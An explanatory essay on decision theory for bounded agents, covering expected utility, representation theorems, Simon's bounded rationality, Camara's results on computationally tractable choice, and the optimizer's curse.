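# Bounded agents and the limits of maximizing a fixed utility function

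## Expected utility and the bounded agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. The agent can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, where an outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. An agent that followed this rule exactly would have to compare every act open to it, assign a probability to every outcome, and already know what it wants.

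Real agents are bounded, meaning that they have limited time, memory, computing power or data, or an incomplete representation of the problem they face. Since the 1950s economists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether such agents should try to follow the orthodox rule of maximizing expected utility, settle for an approximation, or first spend some effort working out what they want.

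To find the expected utility of an act A, take each outcome o that might follow, multiply its utility by its probability given the act, and add up the products:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone planning a long walk thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

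| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |

Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The same ranking of the three outcomes could also have different numbers, such as 2 for getting wet, 4 for carrying the umbrella and 8 for staying dry without it. Taking the umbrella is then worth 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order, and the theory needs some account of where those sizes come from.

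### What the representation theorems prove

The usual account relies on representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in 1944, for preferences among lotteries with known odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). If it likes B at least as much as A, it still does so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with some third prize (independence). Continuity lets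 us measure utility. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is worth 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

In 1954 Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that the odds are known. He derived both a utility function and a single probability function for the agent's beliefs from preferences among acts alone. To do this he had to assume preferences over every conceivable pairing of outcomes with states of the world, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that brings total bliss for everyone even if a meteor has wiped out the human race. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theorem, avoids these impossible acts. It treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions,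 each with a probability and a desirability, and assumes that any proposition can be divided into finer ones. Jeffrey admitted that one of his axioms was "there because we need it". His axioms are also weaker than Savage's in one respect, because two probability functions can fit the same preferences and still differ on which of two events is more likely.

All three theorems assume completeness, which is the assumption that needs the most scrutiny for bounded agents. It is far from obvious that a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Most decision theorists therefore follow Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps in a person's preferences can be filled without violating the other axioms. But there may be many ways to fill them, each with its own utility function, and as the umbrella example shows, two utility functions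 that give the same ranking can still recommend different acts.

### A standard or a procedure

The theorems connect expected utility to patterns of preference but don't specify how the agent arrives at its choice. The instruction to maximize expected utility can therefore be read as either a standard or a procedure. As a standard, it identifies the right act given what the agent believes and wants, regardless of how the agent chooses. As a procedure, it requires the agent to list its acts and their possible outcomes, assign probabilities and utilities to those outcomes, calculate each act's expected utility, and choose the act with the highest.

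Many theorists have meant expected utility maximization only as a standard for choices, not as a procedure for making them. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, quotes the philosopher James Joyce: "No sensible person should ever propose expected utility maximization as a decision procedure". Joyce asks only that an outsider who knew the agent's preferences could represent the agent as maximizing something. In economics, Milton Friedman and Savage likewise claimed only that people behave as if they calculated expected utilities, and wanted critics to judge the claim by its predictions.

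Maximizing expected utility is unworkable as a general procedure for a bounded agent. In *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone walking to a shop for soap. At every step this person could turn round, start running, check a shoelace or hum the national anthem, and each act has consequences that extend indefinitely into the future. Even storing the necessary probabilities and utilities is infeasible. An agent with opinions about just 50 logically independent propositions faces 2^50 combinations of true and false, over a quadrillion, and needs a probability and a utility for each unless it makes simplifying assumptions.

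An agent's inability to compute the best act does not by itself refute the standard. Suppose someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Saying "181 and 457" wins the money, and it is still the correct answer even though hardly anyone could work it out in time. The agent lacks a way to find the right act, but the standard is a claim about which act is right. A critic who wants to get from "no one can compute this" to "this is not what one should do" needs a further premise, perhaps that agents ought only to do what they can reliably work out. That premise may be true, but it needs its own argument.

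An agent also doesn't have to run the procedure to meet the standard. Most people brush their teeth out of habit, and the habit picks the best act nearly every morning with almost no effort. Someone who has decided to go to the shop can just carry out the plan unless something surprising happens. A musician who stopped to compute the expected utility of the next note would ruin the performance. Schwarz points out that habits and rules of thumb like these may be efficient ways to maximize expected utility, although people often describe them as alternatives to it.

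In a blog post, *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, Schwarz goes further and argues that by the theory's own standard, costly calculation is never the best option. Give the walker a third option, which is to sit down, do the sum and then follow the result, and let the effort cost 0.1. If the sum comes out in favour of the umbrella, this option is worth 4.9. If it comes out the other way, it is worth 3.9. Whatever odds the walker puts on the two results, the average cannot exceed 4.9, and simply picking up the umbrella is worth 5. (The argument assumes that the result of the sum carries no information about the weather, which is reasonable, since it depends only on the walker's own probabilities and utilities.)

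This looks absurd, because people clearly should work things out sometimes. One reply is that calculating competes with other ways of deciding, such as trusting one's instincts, and not with the acts themselves. Schwarz is unconvinced, because if every choice required a prior choice of method, that choice would require one too, and so on without end. He traces the problem to the ideally coherent agent, which is certain of everything that follows from what it knows, including the answer to the sum, and so never needs to calculate. A theory of such agents does not cover when someone who does need to calculate should start. Maximizing expected utility can therefore remain the standard for a choice even though the procedure is impossible, but the standard does not specify how a bounded agent should go about choosing.

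### What it means for the utility function to be fixed

Direct maximization is one answer to that question. The agent treats its present utility function as final and picks the act that scores highest on it. This goes beyond the standard because it specifies which utility function the agent should use.

Treating a utility function as fixed in this sense means assuming that it is complete, with a value for every outcome that might arise, and settled, so that its values are not provisional guesses at what the agent would want on closer thought. It also means that the agent does not revise the function while choosing. The walker may look at the forecast and change the probability of 0.6, but the utility of 5 for carrying an umbrella stays the same. The agent need not be selfish, since a utility function can rank a gift to charity above a lavish dinner, and the agent's tastes can still change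 between choices.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, observe that the standard arguments for maximizing expected utility presume stable values of this kind. They ask when an agent should act on its current utility function and when it should first pause for value refinement, which means dividing a coarsely described act into finer versions and working out how much it values each. Suppose the walker in the umbrella example acts on the first set of numbers, but a minute's thought about how bad it is to get wet would have led to the second. The walker then takes the umbrella and loses 0.4 by the second set of numbers, even though the arithmetic was correct.

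### Four kinds of limit

In London and Mohseni's formal model, an unbounded agent considers every conceivable proposition, distinguishes its acts as finely as its control over them allows, and has a probability and a utility for everything. Their bounded agent starts with a coarser picture, in which it groups different acts together and has values only for the groups. Bounded agents can also lack computing power and data. It helps to distinguish these limits because they have different remedies.

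Chess shows a limit of computation. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. Two ideal players who cared only about the result would therefore know it before the first move. Human players cannot work it out, although they know the rules and can see the whole board. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon estimated that there are about 10^24 legal continuations over sixteen moves, eight by each side.

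Someone selling a house is more likely to be short of data. Offers arrive over time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon showed that the best policy is to refuse, on any day, an offer below the price the seller could expect to get by waiting. If there is a last day on which the house is sure to sell, the seller can compute these prices by working backwards from it. But the computation requires the probability distribution of offers on all the remaining days, and few sellers have anything close to that. They can use their own guesses instead, but the policy that is best given those guesses may still do badly.

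An agent can also choose badly because its representation of the problem leaves out an option. For example, you might walk home along the highway because it does not occur to you to go through the park, even though you know that route, would prefer it, and could choose it without any difficult calculation. Simon's model allows for this by distinguishing the acts open to an organism from the subset it considers.

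The remaining limit is an agent's knowledge of its own values. Simon remarks that an organism does not know how much it likes cheese until it has eaten some. In other cases, lack of experience may not be the problem. Many people have no clear preference between losing their hearing and losing their ability to walk, even after long reflection. Schwarz explains that they are not exactly indifferent either, because if they were, an extra £10 on one side would decide the matter, and it may well not.

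A faster computer would help the chess player, but it would do little for the house seller and nothing for the person who has never tasted cheese. Limits of computation keep the chess player from finding the best move, while gaps in a person's values may mean there is no best act to find. If someone has no settled preference between hearing and walking, completeness fails and no single utility function represents what that person wants. The prime-factor example defends the standard against the complaint that it is too hard to compute, but not against the objection that some of the utilities it requires do not yet exist.

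### Simon's criticism of economic man

Simon's 1955 paper put these limits at the centre of the theory of choice. He criticized the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has a clear and ample knowledge of his circumstances, stable preferences and the skill to compute which act best satisfies them. Simon pointed out that such an agent must foresee exactly what the possible outcomes are in order to attach a definite payoff to each. It must also rank all the payoffs consistently and, to maximize expected value, have definite probabilities for the outcomes. He reported "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do perform these computations in situations of any complexity.

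Simon's objection is weaker than it sounds. By his own account he relied on introspection and casual observation, and he conceded that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind. Friedman and Savage had also never claimed that people consciously do the calculations. The paper's proposal about where limits belong in the theory is stronger. Economists tended to treat the givens of a choice, such as the available acts and their payoffs, as features of the environment. Simon argued that some of these givens may lie inside the organism, since an animal's computing capacity restricts what it can do just as its running speed does. The task was therefore to describe a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. This is called bounded rationality, which Simon (2008), in *Rationality, bounded*, defined as rational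 choice that takes account of the decision-maker's limits of knowledge and computational capacity.

Simon's model replaced the search for the best option with satisficing, which means taking the first option found that meets a set standard. When he searched this way for a good move in two middle-game chess positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. A house seller can do something similar by starting with a high price and adjusting it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities.

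Simon did not claim that such methods find the optimum. He separated the question of how an organism should act given its limits from the question of how to extend its capacities so that its acts would look more rational "from the mountain-top of a more complete model". He also anticipated the objection that an agent could count the cost of searching as one more payoff and maximize the total. To do this, the agent would need to know what further search would cost and how to weigh salary against climate or prestige when comparing two jobs, and Simon argued that agents generally know neither.

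## How hard it is to find the best act, and what can be had instead

To maximize expected utility, an agent has to find the act with the highest score, and some searches are far harder than others. Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, measures a problem's difficulty by how fast the work needed to solve it grows as the problem gets bigger.

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2019), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, use the example of a hiker packing a backpack that holds 265 units of weight. The hiker has ten items, each with a value and a weight, and wants the set with the highest total value that fits. Checking every set works here because ten items form only 1,024 sets, but each extra item doubles the number. With 60 items there are more than 10^18 sets, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need over 36 years. With 100 items it would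 need about 40 trillion years.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time. This standard is generous, because even an algorithm whose running time grows with the hundredth power of the length meets it, though such an algorithm would be too slow to use in practice. Faster hardware therefore does little to help solve a problem that fails the standard.

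The class P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains, roughly, the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. It may be hard to find out whether the hiker can pack items worth 375 in total, but checking a proposed list only requires adding up its values and weights. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. The packing problem, which computer scientists call the knapsack problem, is NP-hard. So is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true.

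No one has proved that NP-hard problems are intractable. That would follow if P and NP are different classes, which was an open question in early December 2026. In a 2018 poll of theoretical computer scientists, 88% believed that they are different. Most of the results below assume that they are, or assume something stronger.

### Many decisions at once

The economist Modibo Camara (2021) brought these ideas into decision theory in *Computationally Tractable Choice*. Camara considers an agent who faces many decisions at once, like an investor choosing among dozens of assets or a shopper in a supermarket. Each decision offers a short list of lotteries, and the agent can combine the options freely. The outcome is a list of numbers x1, x2, ..., xn between 0 and 1, one for each decision, such as the income from each asset or the quantity of each good.

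Such a menu is short to describe but contains a huge number of possible choices. Ninety-eight decisions with two options each would fit on a few pages, but they allow 2^98 combinations, or about 3 × 10^29, which is too many for an agent to evaluate one by one.

In the model, the agent's choices come from a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program written in an ordinary programming language. The machine reads a description of the menu and writes down a choice. Camara calls the agent's choices tractable if the machine always finishes in polynomial time, and rational if they maximize the expected value of a single continuous utility function on every menu. The agent doesn't have to calculate with this function or even care about it.

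Camara's condition applies to the choices themselves, however the agent arrives at them, so tractability also bears on Friedman and Savage's "as if" defence. If someone's choices did maximize an intractable utility function, a computer scientist could translate hard problems into menus, show them to this person, and read the solutions off the choices. Bossaerts and colleagues likewise reply that someone whose choices match the solutions to an intractable problem must somehow have solved it. The argument counts against expected utility as a description of what bounded agents do, but not as a standard for which act is best.

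Tractability restricts how an agent chooses across all menus, but not what it picks from any one of them. A program can always store the best choice for each menu on a finite list and print it when that menu turns up. Camara's theorems are therefore about agents that must handle any menu they are given, however large.

### When an agent can take each decision alone

Camara's first theorem covers symmetric utility functions, which do not change when two of the numbers swap places. An investor who cares only about money has such a function, since a dollar from one asset is as good as a dollar from another. The theorem shows that if P and NP differ, an agent can tractably maximize the expected value of a symmetric utility function only if that function is additively separable. This means that it is a sum of separate functions, one for each decision:

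u(x) = u1(x1) + u2(x2) + ... + un(xn)

An agent with a function like this can make each decision separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. With 98 two-option decisions, it has to evaluate 196 lotteries instead of 2^98 combinations. Camara also proves a partial converse, that maximization is tractable for additively separable functions when the agent can combine options freely and compute the functions efficiently.

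If the investor's utility depends only on total income, it is additively separable only when it is linear in that total, which makes the investor risk-neutral. So if the investor is at all averse to risk in total income, no tractable rule maximizes their utility on every menu.

The proof shows that an agent who could maximize a non-separable function could also solve an NP-hard problem called MAX 2-SAT. The input is a list of clauses that each join two conditions with "or", such as "p is true or q is false". The task is to assign true or false to the variables to satisfy as many clauses as possible.

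The translation is easiest to follow for an agent who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so that utility is the largest of the numbers x1, ..., xn. The menu has one decision for each variable, a choice between a "true" lottery and a "false" lottery. There is one event for each clause, and all the events are equally likely. The "true" lottery for p pays 1 in every event whose clause is satisfied when p is true, and the "false" lottery does the same for clauses satisfied when p is false. The agent's utility in an event is 1 if at least one chosen lottery satisfies the clause and 0 otherwise. Expected utility is then the share of clauses satisfied, so the best choice from the menu is also the solution to MAX 2-SAT. Writing out the menu takes only polynomial time, so a tractable way of choosing would also be a tractable way of solving MAX 2-SAT.

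A single construction like this would show only that one utility function is intractable. Camara found constructions that work for every symmetric function that isn't additively separable. They rely on the fact that, for any such function, there are two inputs, a and b, for which u(a, a) + u(b, b) differs from u(a, b) + u(b, a) when the other inputs stay fixed. This means the value of one decision depends on how another turns out.

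Experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and later by Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker, found that people often do bracket narrowly, which can lower their expected utility. Suppose the fruit eater can bet on heads or tails for an apple, and separately on heads or tails for an orange, with one coin toss deciding both. Betting on heads for one and tails for the other guarantees a piece of fruit. Someone who looks at each bet in isolation sees a 50% chance either way, and may bet on heads twice. That halves the expected utility, because half the time they get no fruit, and the other half they get two pieces, of which the second adds nothing.

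### When some decisions depend on others

Most goods aren't interchangeable, so a shopper's utility function is usually not symmetric. Suppose a shopper is choosing where to live and how much to buy of many products, such as petrol, snow boots and swimsuits. Snow boots are worth more in Chicago than in Los Angeles, so their utility function is not additively separable. But once the city is chosen, each product can be judged separately.

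This person can find the best amount of each product for every city, and then choose the city with the best plan. With ten cities and fifty products that come in ten amounts each, this takes about 5,000 evaluations, compared with 10^51 possible combinations. Camara calls the method dynamic choice bracketing. The agent goes through the decisions in a set order and works out the best choice for each as a function of a few decisions still to come. It considers only a small bracket of decisions at a time, and the bracket changes from step to step.

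To state exactly when this works, Camara draws a graph with one point for each decision and a line between any two decisions that are not separable. Two decisions are separable if the utility function can be written as the sum of a part that ignores the first and a part that ignores the second. For the person choosing a city, the graph is a star, with the city in the middle and a line from it to every product. For a shopper who considers breakfast foods together, meats together and fruits together, it has three clusters with no lines between them.

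The Hadwiger number measures how interconnected a graph is. It is the largest number of points, all connected to one another, that can be left after deleting any points and lines and merging any points that a line connects. It is 2 for the star, however many products there are, and for the shopper it is the size of the largest cluster. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. The limit is logarithmic because the work of searching through a bracket grows exponentially with its size, so if there are n decisions and the largest bracket contains log n of them, the search takes only polynomial time.

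Camara's third theorem shows that dynamic choice bracketing finds the best combination in polynomial time whenever the function is Hadwiger separable, again provided that options combine freely and the function can be computed efficiently. The method may need advice, meaning extra information that depends on the size of the menu but not on its contents. This advice includes a description of the graph and represents anything the agent can prepare in advance, such as habits that evolution has fitted to menus of a certain size.

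The second theorem was meant to prove the reverse, that no other utility function is tractable. It assumes the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, that satisfiability takes exponential time even with advice. According to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026), OpenAI's models disproved the ordinary exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. The non-uniform version is stronger, so it is false too.

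Much of the second theorem still holds in a corollary with a weaker assumption, that NP is not contained in P/poly. P/poly is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time with a polynomial amount of advice. Under this assumption, maximization is intractable if the Hadwiger number grows at least as fast as some power of the number of decisions, such as its square root. The case of functions whose Hadwiger number grows faster than the logarithm but slower than any power is now open. Symmetric functions never fall into this gap, since their graphs have either no lines or a line between every pair. The first and third theorems are unaffected because they don't use the hypothesis.

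### The choice trilemma

An agent whose objective function is intractable could instead consistently maximize a different, tractable utility function, which would serve as its internal utility function. Or it could use a rule that stays close to the objective function but does not maximize any single function. Camara's fourth theorem compares how well these two strategies can do.

The comparison uses the approximation ratio, the share of the best attainable expected payoff that a method guarantees on every menu. The theorem shows that, for some objective functions, the guaranteed share of any tractable and consistent method falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. For the same functions, a simple tractable rule that violates the expected utility axioms always gets at least half. Camara calls this a trilemma because a method can combine any two of tractability, consistency with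 the axioms and approximate optimality, but not all three.

One such objective function is the square root of the total payoff, a natural choice for someone who values each extra unit less than the one before. In one example, there are 98 decisions and 100 equally likely events. Each decision offers two options, B and G. Every B pays 1 in the same two events, so all the Bs pay out together, with probability 0.02. Each G pays 1 in an event of its own, with probability 0.01, so no two Gs pay out together.

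An agent with an additively separable utility function chooses B in all 98 decisions, because it values a payoff of 1 above nothing and B offers a 2% chance of 1 rather than a 1% chance. The B options all pay off in the same shared events, which occur 2% of the time. The agent then collects 98, whose square root is about 9.9, and it collects nothing the other 98% of the time.

| Choice | Expected square root of the total |
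|---|---|
| B in every decision | 0.02 × √98 ≈ 0.20 |
| G in every decision | 98 × 0.01 = 0.98 |
| B once, then G 97 times | 0.02 + 97 × 0.01 = 0.99 |

The last row is the best any agent can do with this menu, because each further B adds less than the G it replaces. The separable agent therefore gets a fifth of the optimum. In the same construction with 9,998 decisions, it would get about a fiftieth.

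The greedy rule does better. It takes the decisions in order and, given the choices already made, picks the option that adds most to the expected value of the objective function. It falsely assumes that all remaining decisions will add nothing. In the first decision, B adds 0.02 and G adds 0.01, so the rule picks B. In the second, another B would raise the square root in the shared events from 1 to about 1.41, which adds only 0.0083. G still adds 0.01, so the rule picks G, and it keeps picking G until the end. The resulting expected value is 0.99, which is the optimum in this case.

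In general, the greedy rule guarantees at least half the optimum if the objective function never falls when a payoff rises, and if an extra payoff is worth no more to someone who already has a lot than to someone who has little. To prove this, we replace the choices in the best overall plan with the greedy ones, one at a time. Each replacement loses at most what the greedy choice added when the rule made it. This is because the displaced option would have added no more than that at that point, and it adds no more to a fuller plan. The losses therefore sum to at most the greedy rule's total. Since the optimum is at most that total plus the losses, it is at most twice the greedy total.

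The greedy rule breaks the continuity axiom because it never trades even the slightest gain in an early decision for a gain in a later one, however large. Camara shows that the trilemma doesn't depend on this feature. An agent could run the greedy rule alongside any tractable method that is consistent with the axioms, evaluate both results with the objective function, and keep the better one. This combination never does worse than the consistent method, still guarantees half the optimum, and is not equivalent to maximizing any one function.

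An agent with a more flexible kind of consistency can't escape either. Dynamic choice bracketing allows a utility function to connect some of the decisions, so a sufficiently clever function might seem able to register that the Bs all pay out together. But a tractable function can connect only a few decisions relative to their number. Camara uses this fact to find a large group of decisions with no connections among them. The bad menu offers B and G for the decisions in that group and a single option that pays nothing for all the others. The agent then takes B throughout the group. (If its function prefers 0 to 1 in most of these decisions, a B that always pays 0 has an even worse effect.)

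The proof of this step cites the second theorem, but the surviving corollary is enough to prove it. If maximizing the function is tractable, its Hadwiger number must stay below any given power of the number of decisions for arbitrarily large menus. The groups are then large enough to drive the guaranteed share to zero.

The greedy rule uses the true objective function at every step. In the example, consistently maximizing a substitute for that function fails. The greedy agent does better because it aims at the square root of the total and makes choices that no utility function fits. An observer who tried to infer a utility function from those choices would conclude that the agent was irrational.

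### What the trilemma depends on

The fourth theorem assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, which is a stronger claim than that P and NP differ. This assumption is unproved, but the computer scientists Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if it were false, a hierarchy of complexity classes above NP would partly collapse. Most people in the field would find that very surprising.

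The theorem also concerns the worst case. A method has a low approximation ratio if it does badly on even one menu, and the menu of Bs and Gs was designed to defeat separable agents. If the payoffs from different decisions were mostly independent, the same agents might do well. The theorem doesn't show how often an investor or a shopper faces anything like the bad menu.

A related complaint is that complexity theory pays too much attention to the worst case. Camara answers it in *Tractable Choice*, a short article from 2023, with the example of an algorithm that solves 99% of problems in a minute but takes a year on the rest. Someone without a year to spare could stop it after a minute and, if it hadn't finished, pick something less good. This policy is sensible and tractable, but it isn't rational under the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. Camara concludes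 that people who dislike worst-case analysis should object to the definition of rationality, not the definition of tractability. One alternative definition is bounded optimality, which judges the agent's program as a whole instead of each choice. Camara's reply works well for the theorems about exact maximization but is less convincing for the trilemma, where the poor guarantee is itself a worst-case measure.

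Another difficulty is that a ratio depends on the zero point of the utility scale, which is arbitrary in expected utility theory. Camara sets the objective function to 0 when every decision yields nothing. If every outcome in the example were worth 10 more, taking B throughout would score 10.20 and the optimum would be 10.99. The separable agent would then get 93% of the optimum, although the choice would be the same. The loss of 0.79 is also small compared with the range of the objective function, which runs from 0 to about 9.9. The result about running two methods side by side is more robust, because "never worse and sometimes better" holds wherever the zero is set.

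Camara contrasts these theorems with earlier work on consumers with a budget, in which Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman showed that if any utility function fits a finite record of someone's purchases, a tractable one does too. Tractability therefore puts no extra restriction on what an economist could see in such a record. Camara reaches a stronger conclusion by considering how the agent would choose from every possible menu under risk, and no finite record contains that information.

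### How close an approximation can come

Other methods can sometimes guarantee more than half the optimum. For the fruit eater, whose utility is the largest single payoff, Camara describes a randomized method whose expected utility is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum. It first solves an easier version of the problem in which the agent may take fractions of options, such as 0.7 of one and 0.3 of another. It then picks one option at random for each decision, using the fractions as probabilities.

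Computer scientists call the easier version a relaxation. The most powerful relaxations in common use are semidefinite programs, which replace yes-or-no choices with vectors that a computer can optimize efficiently. For years nobody knew whether another method could do better. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, under which a certain kind of puzzle is NP-hard even to solve approximately. The goal of the puzzle is to colour every point of a network, where each connection has a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other.

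In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, found by one of its models, along with a certificate in Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the proof implies that many optimization problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than semidefinite programming does. For these problems, an agent limited to polynomial time now has a definite ceiling on what it can guarantee, unless P and NP are equal. Known methods reach this ceiling, so there is no point in searching for a general method with a better guarantee.

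Camara's theorems don't assume the conjecture, and proving it would not change the greedy rule's guarantee. The conjecture also doesn't put the same limit on how well every problem can be approximated. Some NP-hard problems can be approximated as closely as one likes, while others can hardly be approximated at all.

### Whether Savage's framework is itself intractable

The agent in Camara's model knows the probabilities, but in Savage's theory the agent must supply them. Bossaerts and colleagues argue that Savage's theory as a whole is intractable "in many, if not most, decision situations".

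They first argue against completeness. Ten goods form 1,024 sets, and they write that a person might need up to 102,247,563 comparisons to rank them all. That number is too high, because 1,024 sets form only 523,776 pairs. The larger figure is the number of ways to rank ten things when ties are allowed. A typical American supermarket has 40,000 or more products, which form so many sets that nobody could compare them all, however the comparisons are counted. But an agent can have complete preferences without making the comparisons one by one, because a short formula can determine a ranking far too long to write down. The hiker with a value for each of ten items, for example, already has a preference between any two sets, determined by the sum of the values in each.

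Their second argument, that finding the top of the ranking may be intractable, is much stronger. The hiker's values add up, so the utility function is additively separable by Camara's definition. The problem is still NP-hard, because under the weight limit packing one item can rule out another. Camara's positive results require options that combine freely, which a budget or a weight limit prevents. Since most people have a budget, many everyday choices are hard even for agents with the simplest utility functions.

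Bossaerts and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which people had five minutes to solve packing problems with 10 to 12 items. One simple rule is to add items in order of value per unit of weight. The researchers graded each problem by how many items a solver had to place by trial and error before this rule could complete the best packing. When the rule worked from the start, about 77% of participants found the best packing. When four items had to be placed first, only about 7% did, even though people put more effort into the harder problems.

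This is good evidence that computational difficulty affects people as well as machines, but it doesn't show that the participants faced an intractable problem in the technical sense. Intractability concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, and twelve items form only 4,096 sets, which a computer can check almost instantly.

Bossaerts and colleagues reject the fallback claim that people come close to maximizing expected utility, arguing that many problems are as hard to approximate as to solve exactly. But their own example is easier to approximate, since polynomial-time algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the best packing. In the hiker's case, even the simple rule of adding items in order of value per unit of weight until the next one doesn't fit gives a total value of 322, 86% of the best possible 375.

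They also raise an objection about learning. Suppose someone can buy ten securities, each paying a dollar if a particular item belongs to the best packing. Savage's theory lets this person assign each security a probability and update it as evidence comes in. In the paper's simulation, the evidence comes from filling the backpack at random, and after thirty tries the probabilities have still not settled. Only 82 different sets fill the backpack. If each try has a 1 in 82 chance of hitting the best one, a person needs about 245 tries to be 95% sure of having seen it (the paper says about 400), so checking all 82 would be quicker.

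The example shows that updating beliefs coherently can be a poor way to learn the answer to an arithmetic question. It is less damaging to Savage than it appears, because his axioms don't require random sampling, and someone could obey them and still go through the list. The deeper difficulty is the one Schwarz raised about calculation, that an ideally coherent agent would already know the answer.

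### Choosing well after hearing the evidence

Working out what the evidence implies may be intractable even for an agent that might avoid all these difficulties because it has only a few options and a simple utility function. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, assumes that the possible states of the world, the acts, the agent's prior probabilities and the utilities are fixed, finite and known. The agent then receives a signal. It knows exactly what process produced the signal, as an investor may know how a company prepares its accounts, but it must work out from that process how likely each signal is in each state.

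Liu proves that no tractable rule always chooses the best act in this setting unless one act is best in every state, in which case the agent can ignore the signal. The proof assumes that P differs from PP. Because PP contains NP, this assumption holds if P differs from NP.

The umbrella example can illustrate the argument. On the second set of utilities, getting wet is worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4, and staying dry without it 8, so taking the umbrella is better when the chance of rain is above two-thirds. Suppose the walker has a forecasting device with a red light and a long logical formula inside. The builder has set it up so that, when the light is on, the chance of rain is 60% if no assignment of true and false to the formula's variables satisfies it and 73⅓% if every assignment does, rising in proportion to the share that do. The chance is above two-thirds exactly when more than half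 of the assignments satisfy the formula. A walker who always chose correctly could therefore tell, for any formula, whether more than half of its assignments satisfy it, a problem at least as hard as any in NP. The device needs only two signals, light on and light off, so the difficulty doesn't come from the number of signals.

Settling for an approximation does not help much if the guarantee has to hold after every signal. A walker who takes the umbrella whatever the forecast gets at least half the best attainable expected utility, and tossing a coin each time raises this to 75% on average over the tosses. Liu shows that if P and NP differ, no tractable rule without randomization can guarantee more than half for all forecasting devices. Liu finds a similar limit when performance is averaged over signals. With a 60% chance of rain, a walker who ignores forecasts has an expected utility of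 4.4, and one who always knew the weather would have 5.6. No tractable rule can guarantee more than the ratio of the two, about 79%, for all devices. This result needs a stronger assumption, on which the security of several cryptographic systems also depends.

These results also describe the worst case, and real sources of evidence, such as weather forecasts, aren't designed to encode a logical formula. Liu stresses that particular sources may be easy to interpret because they have a helpful structure. The paper also identifies a simple method that works when the number of possible signals is not too large. The agent simulates the process many times for each state, counts how often each signal appears, and treats these frequencies as the true probabilities. This can bring its average performance as close to the optimum as it likes, with any chosen probability short of certainty.

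The number of simulations the agent needs is proportional to the number of possible signals and to the inverse square of the shortfall it will accept. Going from 90% of the optimum to 99% therefore takes about a hundred times as many simulations. However many the agent runs, the sample may still be unrepresentative, and the agent will then maximize expected utility correctly but using inaccurate estimates.

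## Maximizing with estimates that contain errors

An agent with inaccurate estimates can search its options perfectly and still choose badly, because the act with the highest estimated utility may not have the highest true expected utility. This failure differs from intractability, where the agent can't find the maximum. More computing power can even make it worse, because an agent that compares more options has more chances to be misled by an inaccurate estimate.

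### Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

Suppose an agent estimates the expected utility of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the chosen option is on average worth less than the agent thinks. This is because picking the highest estimate favours options whose estimates are too high, as well as options that are good.

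The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. They used an option's "true value" to mean the expected utility that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. A firm might pay consultants $50,000 for an estimate when the full calculation would cost millions.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the option with the highest estimate is not underestimated on average. The proof compares this option, the favourite, with the best option, which has the highest true value. The favourite's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. Since the best option's error averages zero, the favourite's error averages zero or more.

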